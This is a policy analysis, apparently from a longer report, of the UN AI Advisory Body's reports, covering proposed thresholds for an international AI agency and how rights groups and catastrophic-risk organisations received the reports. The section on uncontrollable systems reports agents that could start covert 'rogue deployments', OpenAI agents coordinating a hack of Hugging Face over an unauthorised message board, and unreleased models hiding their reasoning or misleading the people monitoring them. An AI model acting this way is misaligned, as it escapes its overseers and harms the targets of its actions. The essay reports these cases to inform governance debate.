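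The list includes something for both framings, but offers rights advocates less than it first appears to. "Grave breaches" is a term from the Geneva Conventions for war crimes such as wilful killing and torture, and has no settled meaning in human rights law. A system that picked out civilians for an army to attack would surely qualify, but a welfare program that wrongly cut off thousands of families probably would not. The remedies on the list also apply only to safety incidents.

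### The thresholds and the watching brief

Paragraph 207 lists possible thresholds for starting a formal process towards an agency. They are the prospect of someone developing uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems, the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state, and any indication that AI systems have qualities suggesting "superintelligence" is emerging. The members said superintelligence was not present in the systems of 2024.

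None of these examples involves discrimination, surveillance or wrongful arrest, although the agency would monitor grave breaches of human rights. Loss of control barely appears in the final report's chapter on risks, yet it was one of the few things the members said might change their minds.

Crossing a threshold would have no automatic effect, because the decision belongs to member states and the advisory body gave nobody the job of announcing that it had been crossed. If risks became more acute, the body's calculations "may change" according to the executive summary but "will change" according to paragraph 192.

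Thresholds also fit badly with paragraph 206, where the members warned that AI systems are so fast, autonomous and opaque that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge. Waiting for a threshold to be met seems to be the same kind of waiting. The first threshold reduces this problem a little, because the prospect of an uncontrollable system would be enough to meet it, and the third refers to early signs. But the second requires someone to have already deployed an untraceable system.

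The body proposed a "watching brief", in which experts would watch for these developments. The scientific panel could commission research on the question, and governments could report incidents through the policy dialogue. The members wrote that continued assessment and dialogue would keep the world from being surprised.

But a government can see a danger coming and still be unprepared. The members estimated that enforcement would take about three years to set up, so a warning would have to come at least that early to be useful.

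The plan was also inconsistent. The UN AI Advisory Body wanted the research on thresholds to appear in the scientific panel's quarterly digests, but the panel's proposed mandate reserves those digests for ways AI could help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals. The panel's special reports on new risks would have been a more natural place for it.

Watching frontier AI also requires access to it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examine their most capable internal models and read the models' reasoning. Each company could remove confidential details, and could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its information. METR acknowledged that needing good relations with the companies had affected some of its decisions, and that it had left out some unflattering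 claims. A UN panel with no legal right of access would face the same problem and probably have less technical experience.

The plan to share incidents depends on governments knowing about them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

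### Uncontrollable or uncontainable systems

Read literally, the first threshold allowed governments to begin a formal process as soon as the final report came out, because the members conceded in the report that nobody could fully control AI's outputs. The threshold does not specify how likely a "prospect" must be, so the word covers anything from a remote possibility to an imminent event.

The evidence was much stronger by late 2026. Early that year, METR assessed whether AI agents inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make one that would survive serious efforts to remove it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

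Agents were also working for longer by themselves. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), they could complete some tasks that would take a person weeks. An agent that works unsupervised for longer can do more before anyone notices a problem.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board in July 2026 to coordinate a several-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

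Unreleased models may be even harder to manage. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that rapid advances had made the models difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

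Mills's sources were anonymous, and the article doesn't describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to judge them. But neither company denied the account in the replies Mills published. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

All this meets the threshold as the members wrote it, since the people building these systems now treat uncontrollable AI as a realistic prospect. It does not show that an uncontrollable system exists, because none of these accounts describes one that its developer could no longer switch off.

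METR's approach suggests a better test. Governments could agree to act if independent evaluators concluded that a company's agents could keep a rogue deployment running for a month despite determined efforts to shut it down. METR's findings imply that agents in early 2026 would not have met that standard, and METR tentatively planned another assessment for late that year.

### Systems that nobody can trace

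The second threshold seems more concrete, but its scope is unclear. Police often can't find the people behind automated scam calls or networks of fake accounts, and many of these now use AI. If such cases count, the threshold was probably met before the members wrote it. They presumably meant something more dangerous, such as an autonomous agent that earns money, rents servers and has no identifiable owner.

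There seems to be no well-documented public case of that kind. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents in the July incident belonged to OpenAI, which published its own findings in August. A rogue deployment in METR's sense might go unnoticed for a while, but investigators who found it could probably work out which company's model it was using.

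Tracing is harder for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Investigators might identify the model and its original developer without learning who set up that copy. The threshold requires a link to a human, corporate or state actor, but the members did not specify whether a link to the model's developer would be enough.

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, treated this as unfinished in its November 2026 report. It wanted countries to coordinate their rules for agents and open models so they could trace responsibility. Four former members of the Advisory Body contributed to the report, including Zeng Yi, who co-led the project.

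This threshold would be the easiest of the three to turn into a proper test. Governments would need to agree on how capable or harmful a system had to be, who would investigate, and how long they could search before declaring it untraceable. Without those details, we can say only that the threshold had not clearly been met by late 2026.

### Signs of superintelligence

The members did not define superintelligence, which usually means a system that far surpasses the best humans in practically every field. No system had met that standard by November 2026, when Mills reported that even the companies' internal models had yet to reach it.

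But the threshold refers only to "indications" of qualities that "suggest" its "emergence", words so loose that almost any impressive result could count. An unreleased Anthropic model produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. Another, from OpenAI, helped prove hundreds of other mathematical results. Someone could reasonably call these results, which the best human experts had not managed to achieve, a sign of emerging superintelligence, though a critic could reply that a chess program also beats every human and that mathematics is unusually easy to check.

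More evidence won't settle that dispute, because it is about what the words mean. A usable threshold would specify the fields that matter, such as AI research, cyberattacks and biology, and how far a system had to outperform leading experts in each. AI research probably matters most, because a system that could improve its successors might make the other thresholds easier to cross.

The World Internet Conference recommended a similar approach, in which governments and companies would set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance. It also said that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks were "insufficiently understood". If so, any precise threshold would involve some guesswork, but a rough number that governments could revise would still be more useful than the members' wording.

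### Calls to slow down

The final report notes that leading scientists were among the strongest supporters of limits on both nuclear technology and AI. By 2026, many staff and executives at AI companies were also calling for limits on AI.

In a June essay, Amodei called for the US government to require tests for several dangers, including loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk that progress would outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

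Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Amodei called for a slowdown in September and leaders of other large AI companies joined in. But the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

These calls support the view that the first threshold had been met, but they don't necessarily lead to a UN agency. Amodei wanted a national regulator. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development. The American policy institute IFP, which put the number of signatories at over 1,300, recommended that the United States work with China on guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. Such an arrangement could move faster than negotiations among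 193 states and would include the countries with the most advanced laboratories. But most of the world would have no say in it, which was the members' main complaint about existing AI governance.

### Governments' appetite in late 2026

AI is still compared to nuclear technology, despite the members' criticism of the comparison. In September 2026 a candidate to succeed Guterres proposed regulating AI in a similar way to nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres urged member states to create a multilateral framework for managing AI risks by the following year, supported by "independent, credible oversight", The Brussels Times reported. His proposal sounds closer to the harder functions than any of the final report's seven recommendations.

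Two days later, a UN General Assembly committee voted on a much milder text, which affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military uses of AI. It passed with 79 countries in favour, 57 against and 47 abstaining, despite objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Some governments may have objected to particular wording rather than to the UN's involvement. Still, only about two-fifths of the UN's members voted for a resolution about discussing AI, and an agency with inspectors would need far broader support, including from the United States.

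## How did human rights organisations receive the reports?

Human rights organisations mostly approved of the reports' legal principles, but complained that the members had proposed too little to enforce them. In the final report of September 2024, the members addressed some detailed criticisms of the interim one, such as its failure to mention the UN human rights office. But they also dropped its ideas for checking whether AI systems comply with international law, which made the final report weaker than the one these groups had already called weak. Few of the groups discussed extinction. Only AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, seems to have openly objected to the subject, in its response to the interim report, *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024).

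### Responses to the interim report

David Kaye, a law professor and former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, wrote a detailed and fairly sympathetic review, *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024), for the website Tech Policy Press. He praised the body's members for guiding principle 5, which anchors AI governance in international law, and thought it could have been listed first. He wrote that, among the main regulatory efforts of the time, only the Council of Europe's draft AI treaty was explicitly founded on international law.

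Kaye also found the principle too vague to guide anyone. He called the interim report's failure to mention the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) "glaring". The interim report also left out the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The final report mentions both, but it gives OHCHR a supporting role rather than the central one Kaye had asked for.

Kaye suggested that the UN AI Advisory Body's members could make the principle concrete by taking a specific harm, such as AI-made disinformation in an election, identifying the law that applies, and showing which institutions could act. They did about half of this in box 6 of the final report. They passed on proposals for detecting deepfakes, taking deceptive content down quickly, and adding binding commitments to companies' voluntary ones. They also warned that governments might abuse such measures to censor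 people. But they didn't name a treaty or an institution that could hear a complaint in the box.

Kaye also objected that the members had started from the concentration of power in a few companies and states, but then recommended making national rules "interoperable", or compatible. He asked why that would help anyone except multinational companies, and why the members had not considered competition law. Derechos Digitales (2024), a Latin American digital rights group, wanted every reference to legal interoperability deleted, fearing that common rules would stop countries from setting stricter ones.

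The members kept interoperability as a purpose of the policy dialogue, and none of the seven recommendations mentions competition law. Shared rules can be a minimum that any country may exceed, but the recommendation doesn't say they would be, so Derechos Digitales had reason to worry. Even so, a small country may find it easier to enforce rules that its neighbours also apply.

Several groups thought the advisory body had oversold AI's benefits. AlgorithmWatch argued that the world is failing on climate change because governments don't act, not because they lack information. It also rejected weighing benefits against harms, since a gain in efficiency can't cancel out a violation of someone's rights. IT for Change, an Indian organisation, similarly asked the body to treat rights as non-negotiable in any risk assessment. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international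 network of digital rights groups, however, applauded the report's overall balance between AI's positive and negative effects in *APC's feedback to the interim report* (2024).

The final report is more careful on this point. The members called AI "no panacea" for development, and in a footnote they asked for experts to rigorously assess claims about its benefits and compare it with the alternatives. They still wanted governance to deal with "trade-offs". Human rights law does allow governments to restrict some rights, including privacy and free expression, but only if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Derechos Digitales and AlgorithmWatch both appealed to tests of this kind. The disagreement is therefore about whether a government must justify restricting a right or can simply weigh that right against other interests. Under a proportionality test, an official who wants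 face recognition in a railway station must first show that nothing less intrusive would work. If the official only had to weigh benefits against harms, the passengers' privacy would be one consideration among many.

Before the members first met, ARTICLE 19 (2023), an organisation that defends freedom of expression, asked them to make human rights one of their main themes and offered a ten-point plan on AI and free speech. Human rights became one of the ten themes that ran across the working groups. But the examples under freedom of expression in box 4 of the final report are nudging, personalised information and information bubbles, which all concern what people see. The box does not mention software that wrongly deletes what people post, such as a filter that removes a journalist's footage of a bombing because it looks like terrorist propaganda.

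### What Global Partners Digital made of the final report

The final report drew much less comment. The only detailed analysis by a rights organisation seems to be Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), published eleven days after the report. Global Partners Digital, a British company with a social purpose, had supported the members' work throughout. It later described the analysis as a joint publication with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) in The Hague, in a website announcement titled *GPD and ECNL share recommendations on set-up of new UN AI Initiatives* (2025).

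Global Partners Digital welcomed some of the proposals and agreed with much of the diagnosis, including that whole regions are excluded from discussions of AI governance. It thought the advisory body had put more emphasis on the urgency of international cooperation than in the interim report, at the expense of normative coordination. Normative coordination means bringing different countries' rules and standards into line with each other and with human rights. Global Partners Digital called the shift an error because it considered this work central to the UN's purpose.

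Global Partners Digital also thought the advisory body had abandoned its method. In the interim report, the body had planned to decide what needed doing before choosing institutions to do it. The final report instead proposed mechanisms to fill gaps in existing arrangements, which Global Partners Digital compared to a "plug-in". It doubted that such additions would achieve much in a field already crowded with initiatives.

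This criticism is mostly fair, since the recommendations omit compliance. But "plug-in" also fairly describes the mandate, since the terms of reference required members to use existing UN bodies and avoid duplicating other forums.

Global Partners Digital's complaint about normative coordination is also hard to reconcile with what Derechos Digitales had asked for six months earlier, since one wanted more harmonisation and the other much less. Both might accept common minimum standards based on human rights law, with freedom to go further, but the advisory body's members could not have satisfied both just by adding or removing passages on harmonised rules.

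Another objection, from Global Partners Digital, was that the UN should build the capacity to monitor risks and harmonise standards before it helped more countries obtain AI. The advisory body's members proposed doing all of these at once. Their global fund would pay for testing tools and safety solutions as well as computing power, which partly meets the objection. A delay may also be unfair, because rich countries are not waiting for agreed standards, and making only poorer countries wait would widen the gap the fund was supposed to narrow. Attaching a condition to the money might work better. *AI Global Governance* (Canales, McDonald and Barber, 2024), an earlier study for the two organisations, had recommended the IAEA's approach, in which countries must follow the agency's standards to receive its technical help.

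Other prominent organisations said little about either report. OHCHR and Access Now, an international digital rights group, do not appear to have published responses to them. This does not imply approval, since the Global Digital Compact took up two of the main proposals within days and groups with few staff probably turned to the negotiations that followed. *Finding the good in the first UN General Assembly resolution*, a 2024 statement that Access Now signed with eight other organisations, is mainly about a different UN text, but one sentence criticises the interim report for not addressing the money needed to close the digital divide. The fund proposed in the final report would help address this, although contributions would be voluntary.

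### Enforcement and remedy

AlgorithmWatch called the institutional functions in the interim report "shockingly under-ambitious". By its count, six of the seven involved only observation, non-binding rules or self-regulation, and the advisory body's members had neglected the seventh, compliance. The members had also written that a regional AI treaty was "underway" when the Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act were both nearly finished. AlgorithmWatch accepted that a binding global treaty was not feasible and asked instead for an analysis of the binding laws that already existed and for guidelines on how other countries could adapt them.

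Canales and colleagues examined 16 existing institutions and one proposed one, and concluded that the UN should start with research, risk monitoring and coordination, and leave enforcement until governments agreed on more. Enforcement, they wrote, would need agreed rules, a review process open to outside groups, penalties for breaking the rules, and a way for victims to obtain redress. They did not expect reporting alone to work. In the Universal Periodic Review of states' human rights records, they found that relying on dialogue with the state concerned often frustrates real accountability.

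Canales and colleagues were also wary of institutions that the advisory body's members admired. They faulted the IAEA, which both promotes and polices nuclear energy, for its slow response to the Fukushima disaster. They thought the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, had harmed developing countries and vulnerable groups by concentrating on punishment. They wanted the UN to assess how any new AI institution would affect human rights before creating it. The final report still uses both institutions as examples, and none of its recommendations includes such an assessment.

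By Canales and colleagues' standard, the final report contains very little enforcement. The policy dialogue might help governments agree on rules, but no institution would review a state's conduct, impose a penalty or compensate anyone. In paragraph lxviii, the advisory body's members listed "remedies for harm" among the harder functions that AI might one day require, if it came to need more resources and authority than they had proposed.

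That reply is unconvincing, because the members wrote in paragraph 41 that remedies were already mostly absent. If a faulty fraud-detection program stops a family's benefits, the family needs a remedy whether or not AI becomes more dangerous. A better reply is that remedies come mainly from national courts and regulators, which a UN advisory body can't create. AlgorithmWatch also wrote that governments have the main responsibility for compliance. But this makes its request for a guide to existing laws look more reasonable, since writing one would have taken little work and no power from anyone. The policy dialogue could share good practice like this, though nobody would have to produce the guide.

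Rights groups later had to work with the scientific panel and global dialogue that the UN offered. In their *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue* (2025), ECNL and Global Partners Digital asked that the dialogue use the Universal Periodic Review and the committees that oversee human rights treaties, despite their earlier doubts about such procedures. They also wanted the panel to write guidelines for human rights impact assessments. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, worried that governments would use the new bodies as an excuse to delay regulation, according to *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

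### Corporate influence

A Google executive co-chaired the Advisory Body, and staff of OpenAI and Microsoft were members. Rights organisations do not seem to have objected publicly to this. They complained about companies' influence on AI policy generally and on the institutions that would follow.

AlgorithmWatch wanted the members to propose limits on lobbying and ways to give poorer organisations the resources to compete. It accepted that talking to companies could be useful, but insisted that introducing governance measures was the job of governments. It also complained that the interim report described the concentration of the AI market without suggesting what to do about it.

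The members shared the concern in principle. In the final report they wanted institutions to engage outsiders "without being captured by them", and in paragraph 40 they asked, but did not answer, how this could be done without undermining the public interest. Under their first recommendation, experts would serve on the scientific panel in a personal capacity, but the panel's mandate contains no rule about conflicts of interest.

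ECNL and Global Partners Digital proposed that panel members declare their sources of funding and that the UN publish members' interests. Companies could not pay directly for a member's participation, but they could contribute to a trust fund for independent experts nominated by the private sector. The two organisations also proposed that the policy dialogue not count a think tank as civil society if it received most of its money from industry.

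Unlike a stricter ban, these rules would not exclude people who know how companies build AI. They would also correct a problem that the members may have accidentally created by proposing that the panel's experts serve "on a voluntary basis". A company can easily afford to let an employee spend several weeks a year on unpaid UN work, but a small charity in Nairobi or Lima often can't. ECNL and Global Partners Digital warned that such an arrangement would make it harder for under-represented groups to take part, and asked for money to support them.

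### Surveillance and missing prohibitions

AlgorithmWatch welcomed the interim report's attention to biometric surveillance, which identifies people by their faces or other physical traits. It asked the advisory body to also cover identification from stored recordings, software that categorises people by their appearance, and emotion recognition, whose scientific validity it questioned. Derechos Digitales wanted a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public places and a ban on any AI system that could not comply with human rights law. Both demands came from a report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights.

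The final report mentions surveillance in several places but proposes little about it. The members wrote that "invidious AI-enabled surveillance" was increasingly documented. In box 4 they listed facial recognition and tracking in public spaces as risks, but did not mention emotion recognition. In box 3 they raised concerns about police and border agencies, including a lack of accountability for human rights breaches, but the measures that follow mostly concern weapons and other military systems. Their own survey gave them grounds to do more, since most of the experts were worried about harmful state uses such as mass surveillance.

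The members called for a ban on autonomous weapons but not on the surveillance technologies that rights groups had named. ECNL and Global Partners Digital returned to this in 2025, asking the policy dialogue to identify systems that governments should ban. Their examples were face and emotion recognition in public spaces, predictive policing, and social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour. Amnesty International (2024) had already asked the Council of Europe to draw "clear red lines" in its AI treaty. Participants at a later Geneva meeting were still calling for bans or moratoriums, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*.

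Someone defending the members could say that governments would never have agreed to a ban. Many police forces already use face recognition, and some governments that support using it to find missing children would oppose using it to follow protesters. A ban needs a definition that separates such cases, which a short report could hardly provide. This is a reasonable argument against including a detailed list of prohibited systems.

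The advisory body's members failed to use language that governments had already accepted. In March 2024 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution calling on states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". Access Now and the other signatories of the 2024 statement strongly commended this passage and urged states to apply it to emotion recognition and gender detection. The members cited the resolution in a footnote, but none of their seven recommendations repeats the call. By the time they published, the EU had also written legal definitions of several banned practices, including social scoring.

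The same nine organisations objected that the resolution treated civilian and military AI separately. They pointed out that no standard divides the two and that national security exemptions can protect police and border agencies from scrutiny. The final report has a similar weakness, because the proposed AI office would focus on civilian uses. It isn't clear whether a face recognition system that an army runs at a border crossing would count as civilian.

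### Civil society's access to the new forums

Kaye wanted civil society organisations to have accredited seats in the new forums and the right to chair them, but accepted that states would make the final decisions. Derechos Digitales asked for meetings that people could join online on equal terms. Davies (2024) wrote in *Response to UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, on behalf of the British group Connected by Data, that the UN would need specific institutional arrangements to achieve the advisory body's first principle, that AI governance should include everyone.

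In response, the members recommended dividing the agenda for each session of the policy dialogue. Governments would lead one part, on national approaches, and another part would take "expertise and inputs" from others, particularly technology companies and civil society. Outside groups would therefore be able to speak, but the recommendation doesn't specify who could attend, who would choose the speakers, or whether anyone except governments could put a subject on the agenda.

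Global Partners Digital was more worried about the AI office, which it expected to be in New York. The UN's digital work is spread across many agencies and forums, and since a 2005 UN agreement, the Tunis Agenda, governments have shared internet policy discussions with companies and civil society. Global Partners Digital admitted that each of these forums had trouble including outsiders. But a group that had no success in one forum could try another, and it feared that a single office would be more closed and opaque.

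This worry is plausible, but having many forums also has drawbacks. An organisation with two policy staff can't follow a dozen UN processes, and it might do better with one office that had a duty to consult it. The AI office's mandate includes outreach to civil society, companies and universities, but outreach is weaker than a duty to consult.

ECNL and Global Partners Digital wanted the dialogue to avoid the General Assembly's rules of procedure because they restrict what non-governmental groups can do. They preferred to connect it to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting with an open structure. Access Now (2025) went further and wanted the forum to host the dialogue. The advisory body's members had mentioned the forum only as one of several places where further discussion could happen. Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) brought together groups, including African organisations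 such as Research ICT Africa and Paradigm Initiative, to ask for a "truly multistakeholder approach" to the dialogue. By then the groups were commenting on the dialogue itself and no longer on the report that had proposed it.

### Extinction and superintelligence

AlgorithmWatch was concerned about the "existential threat" rhetoric in the interim report. It traced this rhetoric to longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is among the most important moral priorities, and said that technology companies and investors had financed its spread. AlgorithmWatch thought the rhetoric distracted from existing problems. It also feared that people could use it to excuse harm today for the sake of a greater good later, which it considered the opposite of a human rights approach.

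The second argument applies to reasoning that the members did not use. They mentioned in one sentence that some people feared an existential threat, and warned elsewhere that nobody could rule out AI escaping control. Neither passage suggests that anyone should tolerate discrimination or surveillance in exchange for a better future. A person can also fear losing control of AI without being a longtermist, because the people at risk include those alive now.

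The argument about distraction is stronger, since ministers and negotiators do have limited time. But AlgorithmWatch wanted serious work on unknown future harms to come "after we tackle currently existing problems". Governments have worked on discrimination for generations without ending it, so that order could mean never preparing for anything new.

Kaye reached almost the opposite conclusion from AlgorithmWatch about the report's emphasis. He thought the members had done "a real service" by describing harms such as discrimination and disinformation, in a debate that others had framed around "science-fiction, civilization-ending tools". The two readings are compatible, because Kaye was judging how much of the report dealt with present harms, which was most of it, while AlgorithmWatch objected to the terms in which it included frontier risk.

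Derechos Digitales and APC did not mention extinction, but groups that left it out were not always indifferent to very large risks. APC wrote that some risks are unacceptable and that developers should halt risky work "beyond a pre-defined threshold", which is close to what people worried about catastrophe ask for. Canales and colleagues said the members were right to include easier access to weapons of mass destruction among the risks of AI. They asked only that any system for monitoring such dangers consider their effects on human rights, including the right to life.

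AlgorithmWatch would presumably have been pleased that the final report's risk chapter dropped the sentence about an existential threat, but there is no evidence that its response caused the change. Global Partners Digital's analysis does not mention the remaining reference to extinction, and no rights organisation seems to have commented on the passage that treats signs of superintelligence as a possible reason to create an international agency. They had some reason to be interested in it, since the developments that might prompt governments to create the agency did not include any violation of human rights.

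## How did people concerned with catastrophic AI risk receive the reports?

Organisations worried about catastrophic AI risk mostly welcomed the proposed scientific panel and wrote little about the rest of the final report. Hardly any of them directly attacked the report's near-term focus or its lack of a proposed agency. Their reservations are clearer from the alternatives they proposed, which included a separate expert report on advanced AI, summits where the main AI powers could discuss its dangers, and international red lines.

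### A quiet reception

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tallinn co-founded, was among the first to propose an advisory body. According to FLI's *Global AI governance at the UN*, it did so with Finland, France and several UN offices during work on the 2020 roadmap. The group suggested the same three aims as in the UN's summary of the plan. None mentions catastrophe, although FLI works chiefly on extreme risks from technology. In 2020 few governments worried about extinction from AI, so they were probably more likely to support a forum for cooperation.

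The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not mention the UN's final report in its newsletter for September 2024, the month the report came out. The newsletter, *On SB 1047, Gov. Newsom Caves to Big Tech*, led with the California governor's veto of a bill that would have required safety testing of the largest AI models. Its news from the General Assembly was about an FLI event on existential threats, including "ungoverned AI".

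The interim report had attracted little more interest among effective altruists, many of whom consider AI catastrophe one of the world's most important problems. A post on their online forum, *Have your say on the future of AI regulation*, suggested that some of their groups might send comments to the UN. The only reply said that the deadline had been extended. The post also linked to a response from the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva organisation that works with diplomats on large long-term risks.

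This lack of interest is understandable, since the UN recommendations were not binding, unlike the California bill, which would have bound the companies that build frontier systems. But as a result, the advisory body's members heard less from people worried about loss of control than they might have, while rights groups sent long and specific comments.

### The scientific panel as a foothold

Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems can deceive people or escape human control, sent the Advisory Body one of the more detailed submissions from a safety organisation. Apollo Research's *Interim Report* (2024) praised the members' work on institutional functions and proposed a UN AI Observatory with three jobs.

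The first was to improve the science of evaluations, which are tests of what a system can do, how likely it is to do it, and whether this matches what people intended. Researchers still needed to show that a test measured the right thing and gave the same result when repeated. They also needed to know when to test again, because a model that was harmless in the laboratory might become dangerous after its developer gave it internet access, even if the model had not changed.

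The observatory would also connect national AI safety institutes through a protected channel. Apollo Research thought it unlikely that every country would have good enough testing within five years, so some would have to rely on other countries' findings. Finally, the observatory would collect reports of harms, incidents and near misses, including reports directly from companies and whistleblowers. If a system caused serious harm in one region, other regions could then quickly take it off the market. Apollo hoped that this work would eventually contribute to a treaty.

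The UN AI Advisory Body did not adopt the observatory, but parts of its final report resemble the idea. Apollo had suggested a "safe harbour" where researchers and governments could discuss the state of the art, and the report described the UN as a "uniquely trusted 'safe harbour'" for researchers to do the same. The phrase may have come from Apollo, though it is common enough that the match could be a coincidence. The proposed standards exchange would also keep a register of standards for evaluating AI systems.

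Apollo's incident database fared worse. The members wanted the policy dialogue to cover incidents that had overwhelmed government agencies, which near misses rarely do. If an agent tried to copy itself out of a laboratory and an engineer stopped it, perhaps no government would know. Yet someone worried about loss of control would want other developers to hear about such an event.

*FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025) lists the final report among the "meaningful steps forward" since the Bletchley summit, without assessing it. FLI did not treat the report as a defeat, but the brief mention is weak evidence of enthusiasm.

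The final report's thresholds for considering an agency could also have helped campaigners. The report named uncontrollable AI as a reason to consider an agency, so campaigners could have argued about whether that threshold had been met, without first persuading diplomats that loss of control was a proper subject for the UN. But none of these organisations seems to have used the thresholds this way. One reason may be that the members published them in a discussion of institutional models and not as a recommendation, so no government had to accept or reject them.

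### What the members said and did

Bremmer had supported an international panel on AI safety before the Advisory Body proposed anything. He and six others, including Amodei and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wrote *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), which set out the idea in the same month that Guterres launched the body. The panel in the final report has a considerably wider scope, covering opportunities as well as risks. Since the report represents only a majority consensus, we can't tell whether Bremmer had changed his mind or accepted a compromise.

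Bremmer later promoted the report through GZERO Media, a company he founded. The introduction to his interview with Guterres, *Can the UN get the world to agree on AI safety*, gives more attention to the exclusion of the Global South than to safety. In the interview, Guterres argued that only the UN was capable of the task. At the Summit of the Future, Bremmer chaired a discussion of the report with both co-chairs and Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. GZERO Media's *What the UN sees in AI* does not name Tallinn or Zeng among the speakers.

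Tallinn does not appear to have published an assessment of either report, but he soon joined another group that asked the UN to do more. A council of former General Assembly presidents had convened this panel, which also included Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) announced the panel's findings on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

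### The complaint that the largest risks were left ungoverned

The AGI panel wanted the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI. It also recommended an observatory, a certification system and a framework convention. It asked for a feasibility study for a UN agency as well, although the Advisory Body's own mandate had already allowed for much of that work.

A study would cost little and would not commit any government to an agency. It could also save time if governments later decided they needed one.

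The AGI panel's urgency is less useful as evidence. The former presidents had told the panel to stress that the UN should address AGI as soon as possible, so it could hardly have concluded otherwise. Its members also included several of the best-known advocates of precautions against AI catastrophe. They may be right, but their report is not evidence that a more mixed group would have agreed with them.

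"Ungoverned" also overstates the gap. Bello counted the EU's AI Act, which had entered into force a month before the final report, among the advances since Bletchley, and credited FLI and other groups with getting it to cover general-purpose models. A developer that wants to sell such a model in Europe must follow the act's rules, wherever the developer is based. The complaint is stronger for models that companies outside Europe keep for internal use, because the act does much less about them. These could include a system that escapes during testing, since it may never have been on sale.

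### Doubts about the UN as a venue

Some safety researchers thought a smaller forum would achieve more. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a page from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, introduces a paper on the summits that began at Bletchley. The page credits the summits' format with winning specific commitments from governments and companies, including the safety frameworks that 16 companies promised in Seoul. The paper's authors include Garfinkel, Ng, Zeng, Bello, Max Stauffer of the Simon Institute and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

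Bello suggested dividing future summits into two tracks. Countries with critical AI capabilities and the companies based there would discuss general-purpose systems, while a second track would cover wider public benefits. The first group could be small enough to negotiate quickly, and nearly every participant would control some part of frontier AI development. Most of the UN's 193 members have no frontier developer to regulate, but they could still delay an agreement or trade their support for concessions on other issues.

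The members addressed this in the final report by arguing that AI crosses borders and that the "illusion" that any group of states could control it would fade. Their argument is more persuasive about the spread of finished models than about the creation of models, which only a few countries can currently supervise. A small group of countries could agree on how to train frontier systems, but it would need other countries' help to trace a stolen or released model.

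Summits are also an unreliable way to keep attention on AI safety, because each host can change the focus. The first, at Bletchley, was called the AI Safety Summit, but by February 2025 the series had become the AI Action Summit in Paris. Four days before the Paris summit opened, Bello was still asking the organisers to add an expert session on loss of control. The UN's attention to frontier risk was limited, but it did not depend on the preferences of a new host government every few months.

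Few of these people rejected the UN altogether. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called it the one organisation where all countries could take part in discussions of AI governance, and in June 2026 published a briefing for diplomats, *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Zeng had told the Security Council in July 2023 that the UN must produce an international framework for AI, and his later work on the summits suggests that he wanted both the summits and a UN framework. The practical disagreement was about which jobs to give the UN, and it was sharpest over the scientific panel.

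### One scientific panel or two

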